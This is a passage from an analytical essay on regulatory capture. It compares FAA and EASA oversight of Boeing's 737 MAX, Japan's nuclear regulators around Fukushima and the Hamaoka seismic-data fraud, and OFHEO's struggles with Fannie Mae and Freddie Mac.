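Foreign airlines can fly an American model only after their own country's authority accepts it, but before the crashes these authorities relied heavily on the FAA's work. The European Union's aviation agency, EASA, accepted the MAX in March 2017, within weeks of the FAA. After the second crash, the FAA invited its foreign counterparts to examine its certification of the MAX, which regulators seldom do with their own decisions. Nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Brazil and the European Union, joined the FAA and NASA in the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

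EASA also did its own review of the repaired aircraft. In April 2019 it told the FAA that it would not delegate approval of Boeing's design changes to the FAA, and that its review of the flight controls would extend beyond MCAS. Its pilots flew the MAX in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft that November, and EASA and Canada followed in January 2021. Both set slightly different terms from the FAA's, including a procedure for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

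The European regulator also pressed for a third source of angle-of-attack data, since the aircraft had only two sensors. The FAA had not made this a condition for returning the MAX to service. Boeing agreed to develop a system that calculates the angle from other measurements. In December 2022 Congress exempted the last two MAX models from a deadline for installing modern crew alerts, but required Boeing to add the new system across the MAX fleet.

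EASA could do this because, unlike the FAA, it has a large staff of engineers who learned about airliners from a manufacturer other than Boeing. It can also keep Boeing out of a major market without closing a factory. But EASA still needs Boeing's data, and because Airbus is European, any demand that delays a Boeing model invites suspicion about EASA's motives. Foreign authorities also leave most supervision of Boeing's factories to the FAA, so they would have been unlikely to catch the missing bolts.

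### Faster production

After the door-plug failure, the FAA barred Boeing from increasing MAX production until quality improved, a step that RTÉ called unprecedented. Mike Whitaker, the FAA's head at the time, admitted that the agency had been "too hands off". In a special audit, FAA inspectors recorded 23 cases in which employees had failed to follow processes or lacked proficiency, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

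Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for 737 production and safety violations (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). A production limit costs the company far more but lets it keep delivering aircraft, and the FAA can relax it in steps as quality improves. By the summer of 2026, the FAA had raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 47, which allows more than a hundred additional aircraft a year (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The agency has kept some control over further growth. In late November, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

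The higher limit came in the same summer as Boeing's renewed authority, so Boeing's representatives may face more pressure than they did during the trial. Boeing has struggled to go from 42 aircraft a month to 47, and says it won't rush. It is also preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs from its commercial workforce, partly through layoffs, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). There is no evidence that Boeing will use the cuts against representatives who hold up deliveries. But the expert panel had warned about furlough rankings because of the risk of such retaliation, and representatives could worry about it even if no one threatens them.

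The FAA may also struggle to find enough inspectors for the earlier stages of production. In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, Behm (2026) told a House subcommittee in March that the agency was failing to fill vacancies and plan for retirements, and sometimes used video for inspections that should be done in person. A third of inspector posts were vacant at the office that oversees United Airlines. A different office oversees Boeing's factories, and the FAA added inspectors there after the door-plug failure, so its shortage may be less severe.

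In November 2026 the FAA ordered fuel tank checks on 60 American-registered 787s because Boeing had no record of required sealant inspections (Ryan 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). Faulty sealant could let lightning ignite the fuel.

That month the inspector general also opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (airliners.de, 2026) reports that the audit covers the agency's recently revised method of assessing risk. The office had last audited the oversight of suppliers in 2008, when it found that the FAA kept no list of suppliers. In 2024 the FAA's inspectors still did not know all the companies that made parts for Boeing.

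## Japan's nuclear regulators before and after Fukushima

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress changed the FAA's rules but kept the agency. Japan abolished its main nuclear regulator after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down for lack of cooling.

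Japan's dozen or so nuclear companies lobbied the government through one body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. The largest, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owned 17 of the country's 54 reactors, including those at Fukushima Daiichi. When the regulator proposed a stricter rule, it usually faced a united industry, much as if it were regulating a single firm.

### A regulator inside the promoting ministry

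From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inspected reactors and enforced the safety rules. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. An advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote safety guidelines that had no legal force. According to Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018), in *Examining Regulatory Capture*, the commission had also started inside an agency that existed partly to promote the industry. Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired the parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident.

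METI moved its career officials to new posts every two or three years. An official might come to NISA from trade policy and leave just as they were becoming familiar with reactors. The same personnel office chose their next post, so a reputation for making trouble for the power companies could count against them later in the ministry.

For technical work, NISA relied on the utilities and on the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a public body founded in 2003 that carried out some inspections and checked some of the companies' calculations. JNES had engineers, many of them from the industry, but in 2011 Japanese newspapers reported that it had copied inspection procedures from drafts by the companies it was about to inspect.

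An earlier scandal, in which regulators depended on an outsider for the tip and on TEPCO for the evidence, had led the government to set up JNES. In July 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric told the ministry that TEPCO had hidden damage found during inspections. Officials asked TEPCO about it and gave the company the engineer's name. They then spent two years on the case, largely waiting for records and explanations from TEPCO. In August 2002 NISA announced 29 suspected cases of falsified records, some from the 1980s. The consequences were severe once NISA had the facts. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by the following April the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

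### Tsunamis and power cuts

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis. Utility employees sat on the committee that developed it, and the utilities paid for the research. Using this method, TEPCO put the highest likely tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi at 5.7 metres. That summer a government panel of earthquake experts warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the effect on the plant, but dropped the request after TEPCO objected.

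TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres. Its managers asked the engineering society to study the question further, and did not start building defences in the meantime. They told NISA about the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of roughly that height hit.

NISA could not have acted on a number it lacked, but it knew enough to be worried. According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), both NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions against this, but gave it no specific instructions.

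A review that NISA ordered might have led TEPCO to reinforce Fukushima Daiichi before the 2011 accident. After the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA told every operator to check its existing plants against them, including for tsunamis. TEPCO was supposed to finish by June 2009, but it submitted incomplete interim reports and decided internally to postpone the final ones until January 2016. According to Kurokawa and Ninomiya, NISA tacitly accepted the delay even though it knew the plant needed reinforcement. By March 2011 TEPCO had done no reinforcement work on the three reactors that later melted down.

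NISA had no legal power to make old plants meet new standards, which partly explains its passivity. But nobody in the government had tried to give it that power, and the utilities had lobbied against doing so.

The rules on power cuts provide the most direct evidence that companies helped write their own regulation. Japanese guidelines did not require plants to prepare for a long loss of all power, on the grounds that it was very unlikely. The parliamentary inquiry found that officials told the operators they need not consider such an event, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. Nuclear Engineering International, which quotes the finding, adds that the inquiry had to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence. The inquiry's English summary attributes the request to NISA, but the exchange took place in the early 1990s, before NISA existed, and the officials worked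 for the Nuclear Safety Commission.

In this case the regulators could have tried to write their own justification, which would have shown whether they could. Instead, they knew what answer they wanted and used the industry's expertise to support it.

### What the inquiries concluded

Parliament's commission was the first of its kind since Japan became a constitutional democracy. Its ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers and a resident from near the plant. In about six months it spent some 900 hours interviewing more than 1,000 people. It also questioned 38 key figures at 19 meetings broadcast online, and surveyed more than 10,000 evacuees and 2,400 plant workers.

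In July 2012 the commission called the relationship between the regulators and the operators "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". It attributed this less to favours than to a shared fear of new rules. The companies worried that new rules would force them to shut reactors and would help residents who were suing them. The regulators had spent decades assuring the public that the reactors were safe, so adopting a tough new rule would have meant admitting they had been wrong. Officials therefore had a reason to agree with the industry even if it offered them nothing.

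Three other inquiries examined many of the same issues. The government's committee, ICANPS, considered adding a team to examine the legal side of regulation, but decided that its three existing teams were already raising the necessary points. The committee, chaired by an engineer who studied failures, wanted to learn from the accident more than to assign blame. It criticised NISA's preparation and expertise and wanted a more independent regulator, but did not make capture its central finding. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of the inquiries, notes that the prime minister had asked the committee to be independent of the existing nuclear administration. Even so, the cabinet had appointed it, while the parliamentary commission answered to the legislature and had stronger powers to demand documents.

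A private inquiry was the first to publish its findings, in February 2012. It blamed an "absolute safety myth", a taboo on discussing the risk of a disaster, which suited the companies, officials and academics who made their living from nuclear power. Its successor, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), which returned to the subject ten years after the accident, recalls the earlier inquiry's criticism that companies could excuse themselves by saying they had met the government's standards. This account comes closer to cultural capture, because people who never discuss a danger can ignore it without any inducement.

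TEPCO's own inquiry maintained that nobody could have expected such a tsunami. Later in 2012, a reform group inside the company conceded that TEPCO could have prepared better and had held back partly because it feared that new precautions would alarm local people and strengthen lawsuits. The admission is valuable evidence because it went against TEPCO's interest, and it matches the parliamentary commission's account of the motive. In 2019, however, a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence because it did not think they could have predicted a tsunami of that size.

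The inquiries agreed that the regulators were weak and too close to the industry, but disagreed about why. In a personal preface to the English summary, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "made in Japan" and blamed obedience, insularity and reluctance to question authority. If those traits would have led any Japanese official to behave the same way, the utilities' lobbying mattered less than the commission's main finding implies.

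### Retirement jobs

Japanese commentators often blame *amakudari*, literally "descent from heaven", the custom of senior officials retiring into well-paid jobs in industries their ministries oversee. In May 2011 METI counted 68 former officials who had become executives or advisers at power companies over the previous fifty years. One had run METI's energy agency until August 2010, joined TEPCO as an adviser in January 2011, and resigned that April after public criticism.

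The custom could weaken regulation without any explicit bargain. Officials could see which companies hired their predecessors, and De Chiara and Schwarz expect firms to use this kind of visible record to reward leniency. NISA was part of METI, so an inspector who embarrassed a utility could also hurt the chances of more senior colleagues elsewhere in the ministry of getting a job after retirement.

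It is much harder to show that this happened. The 68 appointments show that the utilities valued former officials, but not why. The companies may have wanted the officials' knowledge of the ministry, or influence over electricity prices. Nobody has shown that NISA was more lenient towards companies that had hired more of its ministry's retirees, and a comparison among so few companies would be weak evidence.

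Banking offers better data on the hiring of retired officials because Japan has many regional banks. In *Did amakudari undermine the effectiveness of regulator monitoring in Japan?* (2001), Horiuchi and Shimizu found that banks that had hired retired Finance Ministry officials tended to be financially weaker. That fits the suspicion of lax supervision, although weak banks may have had more reason to hire someone with contacts at the ministry. For nuclear power, the documents about delayed checks and the rules on power cuts are stronger evidence than the list of retirement jobs.

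### The regulator created in 2012

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. The NRA is part of the Ministry of the Environment, but the minister cannot tell the commissioners what to decide. A "no-return rule" bars staff from moving back to parts of the government that promote nuclear power, although the law allowed exceptions for the first five years. In 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES, which gave it several hundred technical specialists. Unlike NISA, the NRA can require existing reactors to meet new standards.

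The NRA then made decisions that cost utilities a great deal of money. In 2019 it refused to extend a deadline for building backup control centres against terrorist attacks, and Kyushu Electric had to shut a reactor the next year because its centre was not ready. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the world's largest, after security failures there, and did not lift the ban until December 2023. In November 2024 it issued its first outright refusal under the new standards, turning down an application to restart the Tsuruga 2 reactor because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

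The political scientist Florentine Koppenborg argues in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* (2023) that the NRA resisted capture even though a government that favoured nuclear power took office three months after the agency opened. In Koppenborg's account, the NRA was able to keep its standards strict because it was legally independent and made its decisions in public. Those standards raised the cost of nuclear power, and the old alliance of ministry and utilities lost control over the pace of restarts as a result.

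The results support much of this. The government wanted nuclear power to supply 20 to 22 percent of Japan's electricity by 2030, but in the year to March 2024 it supplied less than 10 percent. By September 2026 only 15 reactors had restarted, and 17 were at some stage of review, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA caused only part of the delay. Courts stopped some reactors, and some that had passed its review waited years for local governments to consent.

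Kurokawa and Ninomiya were far more pessimistic in 2018, calling the changes cosmetic. They said parliament had barely monitored the new authority, and cited a 2016 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose leader said that inspectors were not free to go where they wanted and react at once. Japan amended the law in 2017 and introduced a new inspection system in 2020, so their complaint about inspections was sound but is now out of date. The changes were also more than cosmetic, because the new authority has kept reactors shut for years against the government's wishes.

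A later episode is harder to reconcile with Koppenborg's argument. In 2022 NRA staff held several undisclosed meetings with METI about changing the law that limited reactors to 60 years of operation. METI wanted to exclude time spent shut down from the limit so that reactors could run longer. In February 2023 the NRA's commissioners voted four to one for a new system for inspecting ageing reactors. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it, saying that no new scientific or technical finding justified the change. The staff had first discussed the change privately with the ministry that promotes nuclear power, which the 2012 reform was meant to prevent. This does not prove capture, because the government is entitled to set energy policy and the NRA kept the power to refuse an ageing reactor.

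### Regulation as homework

In his *Conclusion* to the ten-year review, the political scientist Kazuto Suzuki makes nearly the opposite complaint to Kurokawa's. He argues that the NRA became so anxious to avoid capture that it isolated itself. The NRA sets operators "homework", a term Suzuki borrows from a member of the parliamentary inquiry's staff, and passes those who complete it. Operators then treat a pass as proof of safety and have no reason to look for dangers the regulator has not thought of. Suzuki fears this has produced a new safety myth, in which the public trusts the standards as it once trusted the companies.

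Suzuki would prefer the NRA to set a goal, such as protecting residents if an accident happens, and let each company work out how to meet it. This approach is modelled on the "dynamic supervision" of Japan's financial regulator, which discusses a bank's future risks with its managers instead of only checking whether the bank currently meets the minimum standard.

The evidence for this diagnosis comes largely from interviews. George Apostolakis, a former US nuclear regulator, thought that the NRA had isolated itself to prove its independence and that its demands were ruinously expensive. TEPCO executives said that once a plant met a requirement, neither the company nor the NRA saw a need to go further. The executives have an interest in lighter rules, but their remark also reflects badly on TEPCO, which could choose to exceed the standards.

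Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, told the reviewers that private talks with operators would have made the public suspicious. He also thought that companies could not make unreasonable arguments in public. Suzuki replies that companies the public distrusts can hardly ask in public for a rule to be changed, even when they have a good reason. Both points are plausible. The NRA did not always meet its own standard of openness, since newspapers reported that commissioners and staff had settled a policy on volcanic ash in private before discussing it in public.

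Calling the Nuclear Regulation Authority isolated from the industry is an exaggeration. The Authority's minutes of an April 2021 meeting, *令和３年度原子力規制委員会 第２回臨時会議議事録* (2021), record that commissioners had held regular discussions with the heads of nuclear companies since October 2014. At that meeting they spoke with the president of Chubu Electric, who thanked them for agreeing to the company's request to talk. Chubu wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, its only nuclear plant, and its employees had already been rigging the earthquake data for years.

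### The rigged earthquake data at Hamaoka

Hamaoka is on the Pacific coast, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu shut the plant down in 2011 at the government's request, then applied to the NRA to restart reactor 4 in 2014 and reactor 3 in 2015. To pass, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the site could plausibly experience, which determines how strong the buildings and pipes must be. After nine years of review, the NRA accepted a figure of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, in September 2023, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

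Engineers estimate shaking partly by simulating many possible versions of the same earthquake. Chubu told the NRA that it produced 20 simulated waves at random for each case and used the one closest to their average. Kamisawa (2026) reports in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* that, from about 2012, staff instead had new sets of waves made until one gave a result they liked, and that later they also picked the wave they wanted first and then found 19 others to make it look average.

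Picking the wave first and building a set around it could distort the result much more than keeping the lowest of many random sets. Suppose the simulated waves average 1,000 gal, and about two thirds fall between 900 and 1,100. The average of 20 random waves will usually be within about 25 gal of 1,000, so a company that produces 50 such sets and keeps the one with the lowest average can expect to get down to about 950. But about twenty of the 1,000 waves in those sets will be below 800. The company can choose one near 800, combine it with others that average the same, and present it as typical. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), Chubu had a contractor choose from more than 1,000 waves, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

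Kamisawa, who writes for an anti-nuclear group, links the second method to a request from the NRA. In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu to assume that earthquakes on a nearby fault could begin 5 kilometres below ground instead of 8, which would make the shaking worse. The stricter demand seems to have led to more blatant cheating. How far the cheating lowered the final estimate remains unclear. Chubu Electric's *報告の概要* (2026), a March summary of its findings, says the company had not been able to confirm the effect.

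The NRA learned of the rigging from a whistleblower in February 2025, seventeen months after it had accepted the figure. The tip came through an official reporting system, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The NRA questioned Chubu repeatedly from May, and the company admitted the misconduct in December. The NRA usually publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept these secret to protect the whistleblower. This was a clear improvement on the TEPCO case, in which NISA's predecessors passed on the informant's name, but in both cases the regulator depended on someone coming forward.

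The NRA had caught an earlier case by itself. In 2020 its reviewers noticed that the owner of Tsuruga 2 had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in documents it had already submitted. According to news reports collected in the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics*, the NRA inspected the company's head office and later halted the review. Reviewers at Tsuruga could compare a new document with an old one, but at Hamaoka they saw only the 20 waves that Chubu chose to show them.

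A committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other improper practices, and that it could not judge the other 17 (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026). World Nuclear News reports that senior managers dismissed concerns employees had raised inside the company in 2019 and 2021. The committee did not directly link the president or chairman to the manipulation. But top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the permit over delays (ABC News, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2*, 2026).

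This fits Suzuki's criticism, since the staff treated the review as an exam to pass. But Suzuki's remedy might not have helped. A regulator that lets companies choose their own methods has to rely even more on their honesty, and regular talks with Chubu's leaders had revealed nothing. There is also no evidence that Chubu had captured the NRA. Chubu deceived the NRA, which had questioned the company's assumptions for years and made some of them stricter but had not checked the underlying calculations.

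The NRA can threaten Chubu more credibly than most regulators can threaten a large supplier, because Hamaoka has produced no electricity since 2011 and closing it for good would not cut off any customers. In January 2026 the NRA discussed revoking the plant's permit (The Star, *Japan's nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator's HQ over data fraud*, 2026). Chubu's president and chairman have resigned, and the company has withdrawn its applications, though it intends to apply again. In November Chubu gave the industry minister a reform plan and announced action against seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). Japanese media reported on 1 December that the NRA's staff had put the breach in the most serious of four categories (张, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026). A penalty is expected before the end of the year.

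The NRA has been less willing to change how it reviews such data. On 24 November Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, asked it to start running its own calculations. He cited the lawyers' report, according to which Chubu's staff had feared such a check above all and would not have attempted some of the manipulation if they had expected one. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, refused, but said the authority was considering requiring companies to keep important data traceable. Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported the exchange in *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026).

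Traceable records would let reviewers ask how many waves a company had produced and why it had discarded the rest, but only if the company recorded them all. An independent calculation does not depend on the company's records. JNES used to run such checks for NISA, and its specialists now work for the NRA. They would not need to repeat every assessment. At least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments were improper, so one chosen at random would have had at least a 92 percent chance of being improper. In the example above, 20 new waves would easily expose an estimate of 800 gal, though they might not expose one of 950.

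## OFHEO and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Managers at Fannie Mae chose the profits they wanted to report and then found ways to reach them. Chubu's staff handled their earthquake data in a similar way. OFHEO, the small agency that supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, did not notice the scheme for about five years. It then exposed the scheme, fined Fannie Mae and restricted its growth. Two years later the government still had to take over both companies.

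The two companies bundle most of the mortgages they buy into securities for investors and, for a fee, promise to pay the investors if the homeowners don't. They also borrow money to keep mortgages and securities in their own portfolios, and earn the difference between what the mortgages pay and what the borrowing costs. The portfolios can lose money even if every homeowner pays, because a mortgage may pay the same rate for thirty years while the company has to keep renewing its own loans. Fannie Mae had funded fixed-rate mortgages with short-term debt when interest rates jumped in 1979, and it lost money in four of the next six years.

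Congress created OFHEO in 1992 to supervise only Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress had just spent more than $100 billion on failed savings banks, and it knew that investors expected it to rescue these two companies too.

### What the 1992 act left out

The act gave OFHEO less power than bank regulators or even state insurance regulators had, according to James Lockhart's statement to the commission that investigated the financial crisis (*Testimony of James B. Lockhart*, 2010). Lockhart ran OFHEO from 2006 and then its successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which got most of the missing powers in 2008.

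| Matter | OFHEO, 1992 act | FHFA, 2008 act |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's budget | Congress voted it every year | Agency charges the companies what it needs |
| Minimum capital | Fixed in the act | Agency can raise it |
| Size of portfolios | No direct control | Agency can limit it |
| Housing goals and new products | Housing department (HUD) decided | Agency decides |
| Failing company | Conservatorship (running it until it recovers) | Conservatorship or receivership (winding it up) |
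| Lawsuits | Through the Justice Department | Agency acts for itself |

Bank regulators set their own budgets and fund them mostly with fees on banks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also funded their regulator, OFHEO, but it could spend the money only after Congress approved the amount. In Lockhart's time, the delays were a bigger problem than the amounts. Spending freezes at the start of each budget year made it nearly impossible to fill every post.

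The capital rules did more damage. Capital is the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. The act required 45 cents of capital for every $100 of mortgages that a company guaranteed, and $2.50 for every $100 in its portfolio. In 2006 the two companies had $4.3 trillion of debt and guaranteed securities, and their portfolios came to about $1.5 trillion. They therefore needed roughly $37.5 billion of capital for the portfolios and $12.6 billion for everything else. A loss of 1.2 percent on the $4.3 trillion would have wiped out the whole $50 billion.

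The legal definition of capital also made the companies look financially stronger than they were. Freddie Mac could leave out $5 billion of old losses on contracts it had bought to protect itself against changes in interest rates. Both companies could count the full value of future tax deductions, which are worth something only to a company that expects to make profits. Bank regulators allowed banks to count only part of such deductions.

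HUD set targets for lending to poorer households, which eventually required 55 percent of the companies' mortgages to go to families with below-median incomes. Lockhart thinks that these targets, together with the companies' own pursuit of profit and market share, were a major reason they lowered their standards. His figures only partly support this. Loans to borrowers with weak credit scores made up 18 percent of Fannie Mae's purchases in both 2001 and 2007, and never more in between. But HUD let the companies count the mortgages behind Wall Street's subprime securities toward the targets, so the targets may have encouraged risky loans that the companies did not buy directly.

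### Fannie Mae's campaign against its regulator

Fannie Mae was partly responsible for the weak statute. In its 2006 examination of the company, OFHEO described the provisions that limited its authority and put its budget in Congress's hands as a key political victory for Fannie Mae's managers. OFHEO had an interest in this account, since it was describing an opponent while asking Congress for more power, but it also quoted the managers themselves. In November 2004 the chief operating officer, Daniel Mudd, reminded the chief executive, Franklin Raines, that Fannie Mae used to "be able to write, or have written, rules that worked for us".

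After 1992 Fannie Mae tried to keep OFHEO short of money. In January 2000 its chief lobbyist, William Maloni, told Raines that one of the things they should ask for was to keep OFHEO in the yearly appropriations process. Fannie Mae also repeatedly objected to OFHEO using consultants, who can sometimes make up for a shortage of expert staff, arguing that they would see confidential information. When OFHEO's staff presented research in 1997, the company complained that they had used its data and had not discussed the papers with it first. It later suggested that members of Congress could face criminal penalties if they published what OFHEO had told them about executives' pay.

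Although companies are entitled to protect confidential data and dispute a regulator's authority, Fannie Mae's lawyers routinely claimed that OFHEO had no authority for whatever it proposed. The other regulators in this account came to depend on the firms they regulated mainly because experts were scarce or the firms knew more. Fannie Mae's managers worked to create the shortage, and OFHEO believed they did so to make the agency rely on them.

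Fannie Mae also tried to use other agencies against OFHEO. In 2001 one of the company's outside lawyers asked whether HUD might object to OFHEO's new capital rule, since the Justice Department could be asked to decide a dispute between two agencies. In 2004 OFHEO proposed barring anyone from being both chairman and chief executive of Fannie Mae, as Raines was. The company looked for a way to argue that such rules were a matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, and Raines planned to call the SEC about it.

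This tactic failed on accounting. Fannie Mae hoped the SEC would take its side, but in December 2004 the SEC agreed with OFHEO that the company had broken accounting rules and told it to correct its results. An agency with one firm to watch can evidently still get a second opinion, as long as another regulator has expertise in part of the firm's business and gets its budget and staff from elsewhere.

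Fannie Mae took its most aggressive step after OFHEO began a special examination of the company in 2003. Managers had the company's lobbyists use their ties to a congressional staff member to get HUD's inspector general to investigate how OFHEO was conducting the examination. The lobbyists also sought wording in a spending bill that would cut OFHEO's funding until its director, Armando Falcon, was gone. They could threaten the agency's funding this way only because Congress voted on its budget every year. Falcon was still director when Fannie Mae's chief executive, Franklin Raines, left in December 2004.

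### How Freddie Mac exposed Fannie Mae

OFHEO opened its examination of Fannie Mae because of a scandal at Freddie Mac. In January 2003 Freddie Mac announced that it would have to correct several years of accounts. Its old auditor, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed after the Enron fraud, and the new auditor had rejected some of Freddie Mac's accounting methods. Freddie Mac had understated its profits by about $5 billion, largely to make them look steadier, and its three most senior executives lost their jobs that June. OFHEO had supervised the company for a decade without finding the problem.

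Fannie Mae had a similar business to Freddie Mac, used similar contracts to manage its interest-rate risk and followed the same accounting rules, so a fault at Freddie Mac was a good reason to look for one at Fannie Mae. OFHEO would not have had that reason if it had supervised only Fannie Mae. An employee in Fannie Mae's accounting department did make credible allegations, but the company investigated them poorly.

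Freddie Mac helped OFHEO by getting caught, which happened only because its auditor collapsed for reasons unconnected with mortgages. It did not have to accuse Fannie Mae of anything and had no reason to, so this was not the healthy tension between companies that GAO had hoped for.

OFHEO's examiners found that Fannie Mae's manipulation of its accounts went back at least to its 1998 results. Interest rates fell that year and many homeowners refinanced, so Fannie Mae should have recorded about $440 million of extra costs. Recording them would have pushed its earnings per share below the range in which executives received bonuses. After the year ended, the accounts department worked out three ways of reaching the top of the range, $3.23, and senior managers chose one.

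The company's executives recorded $240 million of the cost and left out the rest. They also brought forward a tax adjustment planned for 1999, worth nearly $109 million after tax, and took the rest of what they needed from a reserve. The company ignored its outside auditors, who wanted the full cost recorded, and executives received their maximum bonuses.

Raines then promised to double earnings per share to $6.46 by 2003, and the company gave every employee share options that would pay out if it met that target. The head of internal audit, whose job was to check the accounts, told the auditors they must have "6.46 branded in your brains". More than $52 million of the $90 million Raines received over six years depended on earnings targets.

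### Strict enforcement, little capital

OFHEO's conduct after 2003 is hard to reconcile with capture. It reviewed nearly 8 million pages of documents, according to its news release on the findings (OFHEO 2006), and estimated that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. The figure was $6.3 billion when the company finished correcting its accounts in December 2006. OFHEO fined Fannie Mae $400 million, more than thirty times what Boeing agreed to pay the FAA in 2015, and required more than 80 changes to how the company was run.

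It also froze Fannie Mae's portfolio at its end-of-2005 size and kept in force an earlier order requiring both companies to hold 30 percent more capital than the statutory minimum. Freddie Mac had already settled on easier terms, so Lockhart had to ask its board to accept a similar freeze voluntarily. The directors resisted strongly but agreed in July 2006.

A year later, investors stopped buying mortgage securities that neither company had guaranteed. Both companies believed they existed to support the market at such moments, so they pressed OFHEO to lift the caps and the extra capital requirement, and members of Congress backed them. In August 2007 OFHEO turned down Fannie Mae's written request. The companies were already buying or guaranteeing over 60 percent of new mortgages, and Lockhart feared that taking on more risk would leave them unable to continue. He later estimated that the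 caps had prevented tens of billions of dollars of further losses.

In August 2008, one month before the takeover, both companies published accounts showing capital well above the legal minimum. Lockhart described them as "adequately capitalized", which was legally correct, but warned that the law let them borrow far too much. If Freddie Mac had valued everything at market prices, its capital would have been negative.

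Even a determined regulator could not have closed this gap with the capital rules it had. The extra 30 percent of capital came to about $15 billion across both companies, while the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion, some of which came back as dividends. OFHEO could impose the caps and the extra capital only because the companies had falsified or botched their accounts. If Fannie Mae had taken the same risks with honest accounts, OFHEO would have had no settlement to restrain it with.

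Lockhart had an obvious interest in blaming the law, and there is some evidence that OFHEO could have done more with the powers it had. In the 2006 examination, OFHEO claimed broad authority to set and enforce standards for safe business. It supported the claim with lists of practices that bank regulators consider unsafe, including hazardous lending and holding too little capital for the quality of a bank's assets. If it was right, it could have tried to stop the companies from buying the worst mortgages and subprime securities. It did block Fannie Mae from expanding into some riskier securities, after allowing a small trial. But the caps limited only the size of the companies' portfolios, not their risk, and did not limit the companies' guarantees.

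OFHEO also relaxed its restrictions on the two companies in March 2008. It lifted the portfolio caps because both had started publishing their accounts on time again, then cut the extra capital requirement from 30 percent to 20 percent so that they could support the mortgage market. Lockhart had begun warning in 2006 that the companies posed risks to the whole financial system, but he later conceded that regulators, like many others, had failed to see how bad the mortgages were. Most banks and rating agencies made the same error of judgement.

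OFHEO's weak legal powers probably mattered more than any reluctance to use them. A bolder OFHEO might have refused more of the bad mortgages, but it would have had to defend each refusal in court through the Justice Department, against a company whose policy was to dispute its authority, while also asking Congress for its next budget. Fannie Mae could constrain OFHEO this way without corrupting or persuading its officials. Laffont and Tirole's model assumes a legislature that wants only to serve the public, but Fannie Mae succeeded by influencing the legislature. Mudd's memo is unusually direct evidence that the company intended to shape the rules, which is usually the hardest part of a strict test of capture to meet.

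President Bush signed the reform act on 30 July 2008, and FHFA took over both companies 38 days later. Lockhart doubted anyone could know whether an earlier act would have prevented the crisis, but he was sure it would have reduced the damage. He also thought the companies' long opposition to reform had cost their own shareholders dearly.

### When the regulator runs the firms

FHFA supervises the Home Loan Banks as well as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as GAO had recommended. It does not need Congress to approve its budget, so a lobbyist can no longer use a spending bill to threaten its director. But since September 2008 it has also been the companies' conservator. Fannie Mae's *Board of Directors* explains that FHFA took over all the powers of the company's shareholders, officers and directors. FHFA then appointed a new board, which acts on its behalf and has only the authority the agency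 delegates.

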